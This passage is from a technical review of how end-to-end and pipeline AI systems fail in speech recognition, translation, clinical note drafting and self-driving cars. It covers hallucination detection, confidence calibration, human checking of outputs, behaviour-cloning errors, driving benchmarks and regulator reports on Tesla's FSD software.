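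Billa also looked for the transcript itself by converting Ultravox's internal values, at the positions where the audio entered, into the words they most resembled. By the final layer, 34% of those words occurred in the true transcript. He gave this rough text to a separate copy of the language model. The copy could identify the topic of a news item, but it scored 51%, about the same as guessing, when judging whether a film review was positive or negative. Ultravox scored 84%. A person reading the hidden text would therefore miss much of what Ultravox used.

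Billa also erased the internal directions that best predicted the spoken words. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions did far less damage on most of them. He concludes that the models need an internal text to answer. The shared wrong answers are better evidence for this, because the drop in accuracy seems too complete to prove it. A model that had lost only the speaker's words could still guess, and would get about half of the film reviews right. A score near zero suggests that the erasure also stopped the model from producing usable answers.

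Billa's results on noise contradict those of Papi and colleagues. With loud background chatter, his main cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Two of the same speech language models appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The tasks may matter more, because a system can identify the topic of a news item from a few keywords but needs nearly every word to translate speech. Billa also used synthetic voices for these tests.

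### How much to blame on architecture

Bentivogli and colleagues used the same recordings, editors and basic type of network for both designs, but not the same system sizes or training data. The direct models had 64 million parameters, while the cascades had about 124 million for Italian and 273 million for German and Spanish, counting both halves. The cascades' translators learned from 270 to 550 million English words of translated text. The direct models learned from about 1.25 million recordings, many of them paired with machine translations, and by imitating a larger text translator.

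These differences matter more for some errors than for others. Both designs learned to process sound from the same recordings, and the direct model's encoder started as a copy of a trained recogniser's. The lower number of mishearings is therefore fairly good evidence that architecture had an effect, though the researchers may have missed some errors. The direct model's trouble with German word order is weaker evidence, because the cascade's translator was trained on far more German text.

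The missing words fall in between. The gap appeared in all three languages and was not consistently wider where the cascade was larger. But the machine-made translations may also have had omissions, which the direct model would have learned to copy.

A later comparison suggests that architecture often has little effect on overall quality. Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model, with cascades that used Qwen3, the text version of the same model. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with software that estimates quality. The speech model beat the best of these cascades on five of seven tests, but no gap in either direction exceeded 1.4 points, and people reliably notice only differences of about 2 points or more. The choice of recogniser could matter far more. On noisy YouTube clips, the Qwen3 cascade scored 65.0 with Whisper as its recogniser and 35.8 with Seamless.

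## Whether systems and reviewers notice the errors

Readers can notice some errors, such as broken grammar, from the translation alone, but they have to compare it with the source to notice others, such as a word dropped from an otherwise fluent sentence. Neural translation removed more of the first kind than the second, so finding the remaining errors depends more on having the source or on signals from inside the model.

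### Confidence from competing transcripts

A classical recogniser's search produces a lattice, a compact graph of candidate word sequences with a score for each. The system calculates a word's confidence score, its estimate of the chance that the word is right, by adding the probabilities of all the paths that contain the word at that point.

Suppose a lattice has three paths: "take fifteen milligrams" with probability 0.5, "take fifty milligrams" with 0.3, and "take fifteen milligram" with 0.2. The word "take" gets a confidence of 1.0 and "fifteen" gets 0.7. A reader can see from the lower score that the recogniser had a serious alternative to "fifteen".

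An attention-based decoder does not normally produce a lattice. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so two transcripts that differ in one early word can't share the rest of a path. Summing over the alternatives then takes far too much computation, as Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*. The obvious substitute is the probability the decoder gave each token, but that probability is conditional on the earlier words. Once a decoder has wrongly output "Thank you for", it can give "watching" a probability close to 1 even if the room is silent. An omitted word has no token, so it gets no score.

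Li and colleagues compared a speech recognition pipeline with an attention-based end-to-end model. Both were trained on the same 100 hours of audiobooks, and both got 7% to 8% of words wrong on clean speech. The researchers then kept only the transcripts above a confidence threshold. As they raised the threshold, the pipeline's error rate fell steadily, but the end-to-end model's error rate jumped near the top of the scale because some of its most confident transcripts were badly wrong.

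### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the words with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts words into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of words in group b, N is the total number of words, acc_b is the share of words in group b that are correct, and conf_b is the group's average confidence.

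For example, a recogniser writes 1,000 words. It gives 800 of them an average confidence of 0.95, and 720 of those (90%) are right. It gives the other 200 an average confidence of 0.60, and 80 of those (40%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A useful confidence score must rank wrong words below right ones as well as have a low ECE. This recogniser got 800 of its 1,000 words right, so it could achieve an ECE of zero by giving every word a confidence of 0.8, but nobody could use that score to find an error. Even a score that meets both requirements does not measure omissions, because the calculation includes only words in the transcript.

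To get better confidence scores, Li and colleagues trained a small separate network on the decoder's internal values, using transcripts in which each word was marked right or wrong. The network added 0.4% to the model's size. They rated the scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every word the average accuracy. On clean speech, the raw token probabilities rated −0.18. Rescaling them to match accuracy on other recordings raised this to 0.27, and the separate network, also rescaled, reached 0.35. Rescaling produced most of the improvement, but it can't change which words rank highest. Only the separate network removed the jump in errors among the most confident transcripts.

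In *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) also found that rescaling worked well when combined with a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens.

These remedies work best on speech that resembles the training data. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), separate confidence networks raised a standard ranking score for whole utterances from about 70% to about 90% on audiobooks. Their advantage shrank as the recordings became less like the training data, and recognisers hallucinate most on such unfamiliar recordings.

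### Detecting invented speech

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. They trained and tested several detectors on Barański and colleagues' earnings-call clips, about a quarter of which had made Whisper large v3 hallucinate. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

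| What the detector used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whisper's built-in confidence signals | 23.6% |
| A language model reading the transcript | 32.8% |
| The transcript's wording and timing | 37.7% |
| Whisper's internal values while writing | 62.1% |
| Wording and timing, plus a correct human transcript | 62.8% |
| Internal values, plus a correct human transcript | 68.3% |

The last two detectors are useful for testing a recogniser but not for checking new recordings, which have no correct transcript. The best practical detector used Whisper's internal values. It caught two-thirds of the hallucinations, and 58% of its alarms were right.

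Those alarms would be much less reliable in ordinary use. The published figures imply that the detector also flagged roughly 9% of the clips without hallucinations. If it performed equally well on speech like that in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, where Whisper hallucinated in 1.4% of segments, about nine in ten alarms would be false. The earnings-call clips were unusually difficult, so the share of false alarms in ordinary use might be lower.

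Three of the approaches (text statistics, a language model and internal values) missed the same 12% of hallucinations. Nearly all of these were single small words such as "was" or "The", which Jasiński and colleagues consider impossible to identify without the audio.

Some values in Whisper's encoder also differ between recordings on which it hallucinates and those on which it does not, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Adjusting these values reduced the share of recordings without speech on which Whisper large v3 hallucinated from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

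### Detecting invented translations

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), the benchmark study for translation, studied hallucinations that occurred without deliberate provocation. The researchers trained a German-to-English model on news and similar text, then had it translate about 1.3 million sentences of the same kind. Hallucinations were too rare to find by random sampling, so professional translators judged 3,415 translations that various detectors had flagged as suspicious. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations. In one hallucination, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

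Among the detectors that needed no human translation, the average log probability of the translation's tokens was both the simplest and the best. It did about as well as COMET, a quality measure that compares the output with a human translation.

This is compatible with the finding that end-to-end recognisers are overconfident, because the average covers the whole sentence, including the unlikely words where the translation departs from the source. The test text also resembled the training data, and any confidence score works better on such text. Of 200 sampled translations that the signal flagged, about a third were correct, so it was far from precise.

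Other detectors gave mixed results:

- Guerreiro and colleagues translated each sentence ten more times with random parts of the network switched off. Hallucinations tended to change from run to run, so disagreement was a fairly good warning. (Koenecke and colleagues used the same idea when they ran Whisper twice.)
- Counting the source words that received almost no attention worked nearly as well as probability. A related measure, which checked whether attention was concentrated on the marker that ends the source sentence, mostly flagged correct translations.
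- A program that looked for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 translations with loops.

Attention only roughly indicates how much the source influenced the output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) estimated that influence more directly by measuring how much each source word contributed to the translation. A small detector built on these measurements clearly outperformed one based on quality estimation when tested on real hallucinations.

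Quality estimation software scores a translation using only the source and the output. The leading system, COMET-QE, was good at finding ordinary errors but missed almost all the translations that had nothing to do with the source. If Guerreiro and colleagues had flagged only translations with both a low COMET-QE score and low probability, they would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that low probability alone had found. One possible reason is that quality estimation systems are trained on few terrible translations.

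COMET-QE was much better at choosing among alternatives. The researchers generated ten new versions of each of the 200 flagged translations and used COMET-QE to pick one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. Most of the hallucinations had therefore occurred by chance, in a model that could translate the sentence properly.

The study included a translation only if at least one detector had flagged it, so the results can't show how many hallucinations all of the detectors missed.

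Newer methods compare the meaning of a source sentence with that of its translation by turning both into vectors. This works for sentences from any language, and unrelated sentences get a similarity close to zero. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites several studies in which this comparison detected hallucinations better than COMET.

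A sentence that is close to the right meaning but wrong in one detail is harder to detect. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector that marks individual invented words in translations from Sinhala into English. To train it, its developers created artificial errors by swapping names, changing numbers and reversing who did what to whom, changes that can still leave a good English sentence. Good results on artificial errors may not carry over to real ones, because when Guerreiro and colleagues tested an older detector trained on artificial errors, most of the real translations it flagged were correct.

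*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes language models' hallucinations as different in kind from those of older translation systems, so detectors built for the older systems may also not suit language models. For example, a program that counts repeated phrases will not find an added sentence.

### What readers notice

Awkward language reduces readers' trust more than a wrong meaning does. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news. The fourth translation was good for one group, awkward for a second, and fluent but misleading for a third. Participants rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each passage.

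The awkward translation cut average trust from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Seeing the human translation did not significantly lower readers' trust in the misleading one either. This was a small pilot with one example of each error, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers had understood the human translation.

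Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 2025) ran a larger experiment that gave people a reason to care about the meaning. They asked 452 museum visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors saw each Spanish message with an English translation and chose which of two pictures it described. In one message, the speaker said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs". The correct picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed notes on a wall.

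Only visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all types of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. Those who knew none did not reliably notice even the awkward English, so people can miss errors that are visible in the output. Visitors were about as confident in their choices with bad translations as with good ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people often relied on translations because they had no way to check them, rather than because they assumed the translations were right.

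### Giving readers something to compare

Such readers can check the output with backtranslation, in which software translates it back into their own language. This can mislead them, because the second translation may add an error or hide one. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared backtranslation with quality estimation. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. One group saw a backtranslation, and the other saw a label based on COMET-QE's score.

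Backtranslation was better than the label at exposing dangerous errors. One sentence told the patient to take two antibiotics, and bilingual physicians rated its translation as inadequate and highly risky. Of the physicians who saw a backtranslation, 94% correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a life-threatening error about epilepsy medicine, the figures were 97% and 80%. Nine translations carried at least moderate clinical risk, and COMET-QE had rated two of them as consistent with the source.

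But the physicians who saw the label made better decisions overall, on a measure that also counted their confidence. They did better on good translations, while those who saw backtranslations did better on bad ones. The choice of aid therefore depends on how much worse it is to hand over a dangerous instruction than to withhold a good one.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person judged whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share, first alone and then with one of the aids. Half of the translations were safe.

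| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from both the original and a backtranslation | 76.5% |

All the aids except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. Highlighting marked words that participants could not read. The last two aids gave them English to compare. The written assessment led people to abandon a correct decision in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for backtranslation, yet they rated the two equally helpful. In most groups, people still recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones.

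### Checking AI-written medical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Physicians who use them were present at the consultation, so they can check the draft against their memory. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at a California health system review 356 drafts. The physicians reported that 18% had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 5.3% had errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. These figures include only errors that the physicians noticed.

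Physicians left 15% of a separate set of 960 drafts unedited. A careful reader would also leave many unchanged, because the physicians had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they reviewed. The unedited drafts may still be a sign that people are tempted to stop checking reliable tools, as a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues.

Measured error rates for scribes depend heavily on how reviewers are told to check the notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to check 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing models raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

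Few studies test whether physicians catch the errors. *From authoring to editing* notes that research on scribes in use has mostly measured time saved and workload. A 2025 simulation tested physicians on a related task, answering patients' messages. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

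Human review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical speech technology, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing.

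## Driving: how a learned driver goes wrong

A reader can check a translation or a medical note before anyone acts on it, but an automated car acts on its model's output many times a second. Each action changes what the car's cameras record next, so a steering error affects the model's next input.

### Copying a human driver

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy recorded human actions from the inputs that accompanied them. For driving, developers record images of the road ahead and the driver's steering, then train a network to produce that steering from the images. ALVINN learned to steer this way in 1989, and so did a later radio-controlled car, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

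Good drivers stay near the centre of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back to it. For NVIDIA's 2016 system, Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the middle one would have if the car had been off-centre, and software simulated other shifts and rotations. The researchers paired each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

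Bojarski and colleagues' car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. They counted each human intervention in their simulator as six seconds of lost autonomy. By that measure, 98% autonomy means somebody takes over about every five minutes.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε in situations the human driver met. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the model would make Tε mistakes per drive on average. But a mistake can put the car in a situation the human never met, where the model has no relevant training and its error rate may be much higher than ε.

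*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of how bad this can get. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the model never recovers, that decision and all the later ones are wrong, which makes T − t + 1 wrong decisions. The expected total is

Σ_t ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1),

which is about T²ε/2 when Tε is small. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the length of the drive that the mistake can spoil.

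With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the model makes on average 0.1 wrong decisions per drive if mistakes have no after-effects, and about 4.9 if it never recovers from its first mistake. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the expected total penalty for behaviour cloning exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, which is 10 in this example. The bound is higher than 4.9 because ε is an average over the whole drive, and the mistakes may be concentrated at the start. A 10% chance of a mistake at the first decision and no chance at the other 99 also averages 0.001. If that first mistake leads to the full penalty on all 100 decisions, the expected total is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

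Most driving errors are easier to recover from than that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) measures recoverability with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Drifting slightly out of the lane might take five steps to correct, so u would be 5. If a mistake can be irreversible, u can be as large as T.

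They also proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A model first learns from recordings of the expert driving, then drives while software records the situations it gets into. The expert supplies the right action for each situation. Developers add these examples to the training data, train a new model on everything collected so far, and repeat the process.

DAgger changes the bound from T²ε to uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. With u = 5, the main term in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. However, the two bounds use different error rates. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error rate on situations that the models got into, which may be harder than the expert's. DAgger also does not improve the bound in the worst case, when u is close to T.

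Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. On a public road, it would mean letting a partly trained model steer into trouble. NVIDIA's shifted images provided some of the same lessons without that risk. (Exposure bias in translation has the same cause.)

### Training on simulated mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested how well behaviour cloning worked with much more data. The network, built at Waymo, learned from about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was not camera images but a map of the scene from above, drawn by a separate perception system, with boxes for other road users. From this the network planned a path for a separate controller to follow. Pure imitation was still not good enough, and the simulated car got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

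The researchers then altered some of the recordings by moving the car up to half a metre in the middle of its path, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the researchers added training penalties for both. For a random half of the examples, they also stopped rewarding similarity to the human driver, which gave the penalties more influence.

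They tested each version in 20 variations of several situations. When the car started off-centre as it approached a bend, the purely imitative version never recovered. Adding altered paths alone let it recover in half the cases, and the final version recovered in all of them. The final version hit a parked car in 10% of cases, compared with about half for the others. It was sometimes too aggressive, and twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass a slow car.

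ChauffeurNet's learned planner had readable inputs and outputs, so its failure to recover came from behaviour cloning, not from the loss of intermediate outputs. An engineered pipeline with a planner trained by behaviour cloning could fail the same way.

Bansal and colleagues drove a real car with the final model but judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected further progress from exploring rare situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and is trained to favour the ones that turn out well. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as the second stage of training for current end-to-end driving models, after behaviour cloning. It lets a model learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, but the results depend on how realistic the simulator is and what the developers choose to reward.

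### Misleading cues

A model can also copy a driver's actions accurately for the wrong reasons. Bansal and colleagues worried that their network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. In recordings, the human always begins to brake before the car stops, but when the network drives, nobody has begun to brake, so it might never stop. They hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to use other information.

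de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this problem more generally. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This works well on recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the model brakes. Covering the dashboard would improve its driving.

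The researchers reproduced this effect in Atari games by adding a number to the screen that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, the number helped a model predict an expert's moves in new recordings but made it worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two models that were identical except that one had access to the car's past positions. That model predicted human driving better, but it needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other, and travelled about half as far. It also had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), though these counts varied widely.

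Recordings alone often aren't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the best subset by letting the network act, or by asking an expert about situations in which different subsets led to different actions. This mistake is unlikely in a rule-based pipeline, because an engineer would have to write a rule to brake when the brake light is on.

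*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion in which a model with access to past observations learns to repeat its previous action. In the similar inertia problem, a car that has stopped fails to start again. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, for example at a red light. A model that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn that zero speed means "do not accelerate".

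Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured the inertia problem in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a failure when the car stayed still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of such failures rose with the amount of data. Most of the best overall results came from models trained on only 10 hours. All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so extra hours added waiting at lights but little variety. The result therefore doesn't show that more varied data would make driving worse.

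Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The network learned to use visual cues such as open road ahead. The improved model completed 97% of drives in an empty town it had trained in, but 24% in an unfamiliar town with new weather and dense traffic. Under the harder conditions, a system that first estimated a few readable quantities and used them to drive completed 10%. Codevilla and colleagues argue that such systems should not suffer from inertia in theory, but that they miss hazards their designers did not include and can't recover from perception errors.

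The kind of failure also depended on chance. Two copies of the improved model were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. Researchers who compare two architectures using one training run of each could therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of the design.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard in driving and robotics, and notes that each case has needed either its own fix or expensive expert help, as in DAgger. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

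### Why recorded drives are a poor test

An open-loop test gives a model recorded inputs and compares its planned path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, so its actions change its later inputs. Open-loop tests are easy to run and use real traffic, but every prediction starts from a position that a competent human reached, so errors can't accumulate. The car's speed also already reflects the human's decisions.

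*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) showed how misleading this can be. nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. The researchers built a small network that used no camera or lidar data, only 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and intended direction. Following common practice, they derived the intended direction from where the human driver actually went over the next three seconds.

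The network built by Zhai and colleagues planned paths that were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% compared with 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

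In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) attribute its success partly to the nuScenes data, 73.9% of which shows a car driving straight ahead. They also found that VAD, a full camera-based planner, had learned to plan mainly from the car's speed. When they gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths barely changed. When they falsely set the car's speed to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd.

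Better measures help somewhat. When Li and colleagues counted how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, those from a network without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD. The newer NAVSIM test scores a planned path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort instead of closeness to the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both measures with results from closed-loop simulation. Across seven models, distance from the human's path had no significant relationship with driving performance. NAVSIM scores ranked eight models in nearly the same order as closed-loop scores did (correlation 0.90).

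That is encouraging, although eight models is a small sample and the two rankings were not identical. SafeDrive, a cautious model, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say their scoring rules leave those penalties out of the main score, so the reason remains unclear.

ChauffeurNet provides a more direct comparison because its versions shared the same data and basic network. The purely imitative version predicted human paths more accurately on 10,000 recorded examples than the final version did, but the final version drove much better.

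### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes and 44 types of hazard. A route's driving score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. The success rate counts only routes completed without an offence.

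UniAD, from 2023, has a driving score of 45.8 and a success rate of 16%. Among the sensor-based models that Wang and colleagues list, SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score, 89.2, and a success rate of 70%. The test conditions are easy in some respects. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the routes are only about 150 metres long, contain one hazard each, and are in towns that also appear in the training data. Several newer models also learned from a better simulated expert than the older ones, so the improvement is not all due to architecture.

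*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a harder test, made up of 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one has a familiar CARLA hazard and the other has a changed version of it, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The table gives results for seven of the eight systems tested.

| System | Type | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes |
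|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Jointly trained, six cameras | 45.8 | 36% | 28% |
| HiP-AD | Jointly trained, six cameras | 86.8 | 71% | 57% |
| TransFuser++ | Jointly trained, camera and lidar | 84.2 | 79% | 61% |
| Orion | Uses a language model, six cameras | 77.8 | 52% | 46% |
| SimLingo | Uses a language model, one camera | 85.1 | 79% | 55% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned planner, given exact object positions | 92.4 | 85% | 58% |
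| PDMLite-F2D | Hand-written rules, given exact simulator data | 97.0 | 97% | 95% |

The comparison does not include a complete engineered pipeline with its own perception. The last two systems are planners that receive perfect information from the simulator, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. For the same reason, perception errors can't explain PlanT 2.0's large drop. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from some roadworks but left a large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. It had apparently learned to associate particular objects with particular manoeuvres, without learning that a car needs clear space.

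*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) also suggests that perception is not always the main limitation. Replacing the exact scene data in the planner PLUTO with features from VAD's cameras reduced its driving score only from 64.7 to 61.4. Giving VAD exact data raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8, while changes to its internal design and training raised it to 56.4. The form in which a planner received lane data could matter more. Another planner scored 37.8 when given points spread along the whole of each lane, and 58.8 when given only the part of the lane near the car.

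Language models did not solve the problem either. SimLingo can describe its driving in text, but when pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it often described a car or cyclist that was not there. SimLingo collided in 87% of these cases. *Bench2Drive-Plan* also includes InstructDriver, a language model that receives a written description of the scene and writes a reasoning trace before its planned path. Even with exact scene data, InstructDriver completed only 24% of Bench2Drive routes without an offence.

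### Driving on and standing still

The learned models did worst when the right response was itself unfamiliar. In one Fail2Drive scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the models often failed to stop. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed. It also misjudged the angle of badly parked cars but sometimes avoided them anyway. The accuracy of a jointly trained model's intermediate outputs therefore doesn't always match the quality of its driving.

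Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models on a road blocked by a wall, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four models they analysed in detail, including the one with lidar, fell from around 100 to 0. The researchers conclude that the models fall back on familiar behaviour, usually following the lane, instead of stopping or waiting. The models did much better when an unfamiliar object required ordinary braking, and a combined measure of driving score and success fell by only about 7% on average.

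A rule-based planner is more likely to freeze when no rule covers the situation. Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a narrow street, and the only way past is across a solid line that the rules forbid crossing. The planner finds no permitted path, so the car waits indefinitely. Passengers and other drivers will notice this quickly, and it usually does less harm than driving into an obstacle, although a stationary car can block an ambulance. The planner stops only if perception reports the obstacle correctly. In Tempe, Uber's rules kept the car moving because they relied on wrong predictions about the pedestrian.

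A cloned model can also stand still, as the inertia problem shows, and from outside it may look the same as a stuck rule-based planner. An engineer can find the rule that excluded each of the planner's paths and add an exception for blocked lanes. But Codevilla and colleagues had to infer inertia from patterns across many simulated drives, and more of the same data made it worse.

Writing exceptions takes work, and someone has to know that they are needed. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based driver's rules by hand to handle the new scenarios, so its 95% success rate on altered routes does not show that the rules generalised.

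## Driving: what the incident records show

Simulators can show how a learned driving system fails, but only records from public roads show how often it fails in traffic and who gets hurt. Most of the evidence about end-to-end driving concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises.

### Tesla replaces its driving code

Tesla released version 12 of FSD in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced everything between the cameras and the car's controls with a single neural network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written C++. Tesla trained the network on driving data from its customers' cars. Versions 13 and 14 added audio input and reasoning over several seconds of driving.

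The phrase "a single network" describes how the car drives, but the product has other parts. US regulators' documents mention a system meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly, a screen that shows which traffic lights the car has detected, and monitoring of the driver's attention. A Tesla can therefore drive badly, fail to warn its driver, or both.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. Its opening summary, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars. The reports fall into three groups, with some overlap because some owners complained of more than one fault:

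| Alleged fault | Owners' complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six crash reports about red lights, the Tesla drove into the junction against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured people. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop.

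A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have misread the light, for example by taking a green arrow for another lane as its own. Or it may have detected the red light correctly and moved anyway, perhaps because a car in the next lane pulled away. A hand-written rule against moving on red would prevent the second error but not the first. A learned network could make either error, because neighbouring cars often set off together in recordings of human driving. NHTSA's summary does not establish which happened, but some owners said the car's screen had failed to show the correct colour, which suggests misreading in those cases.

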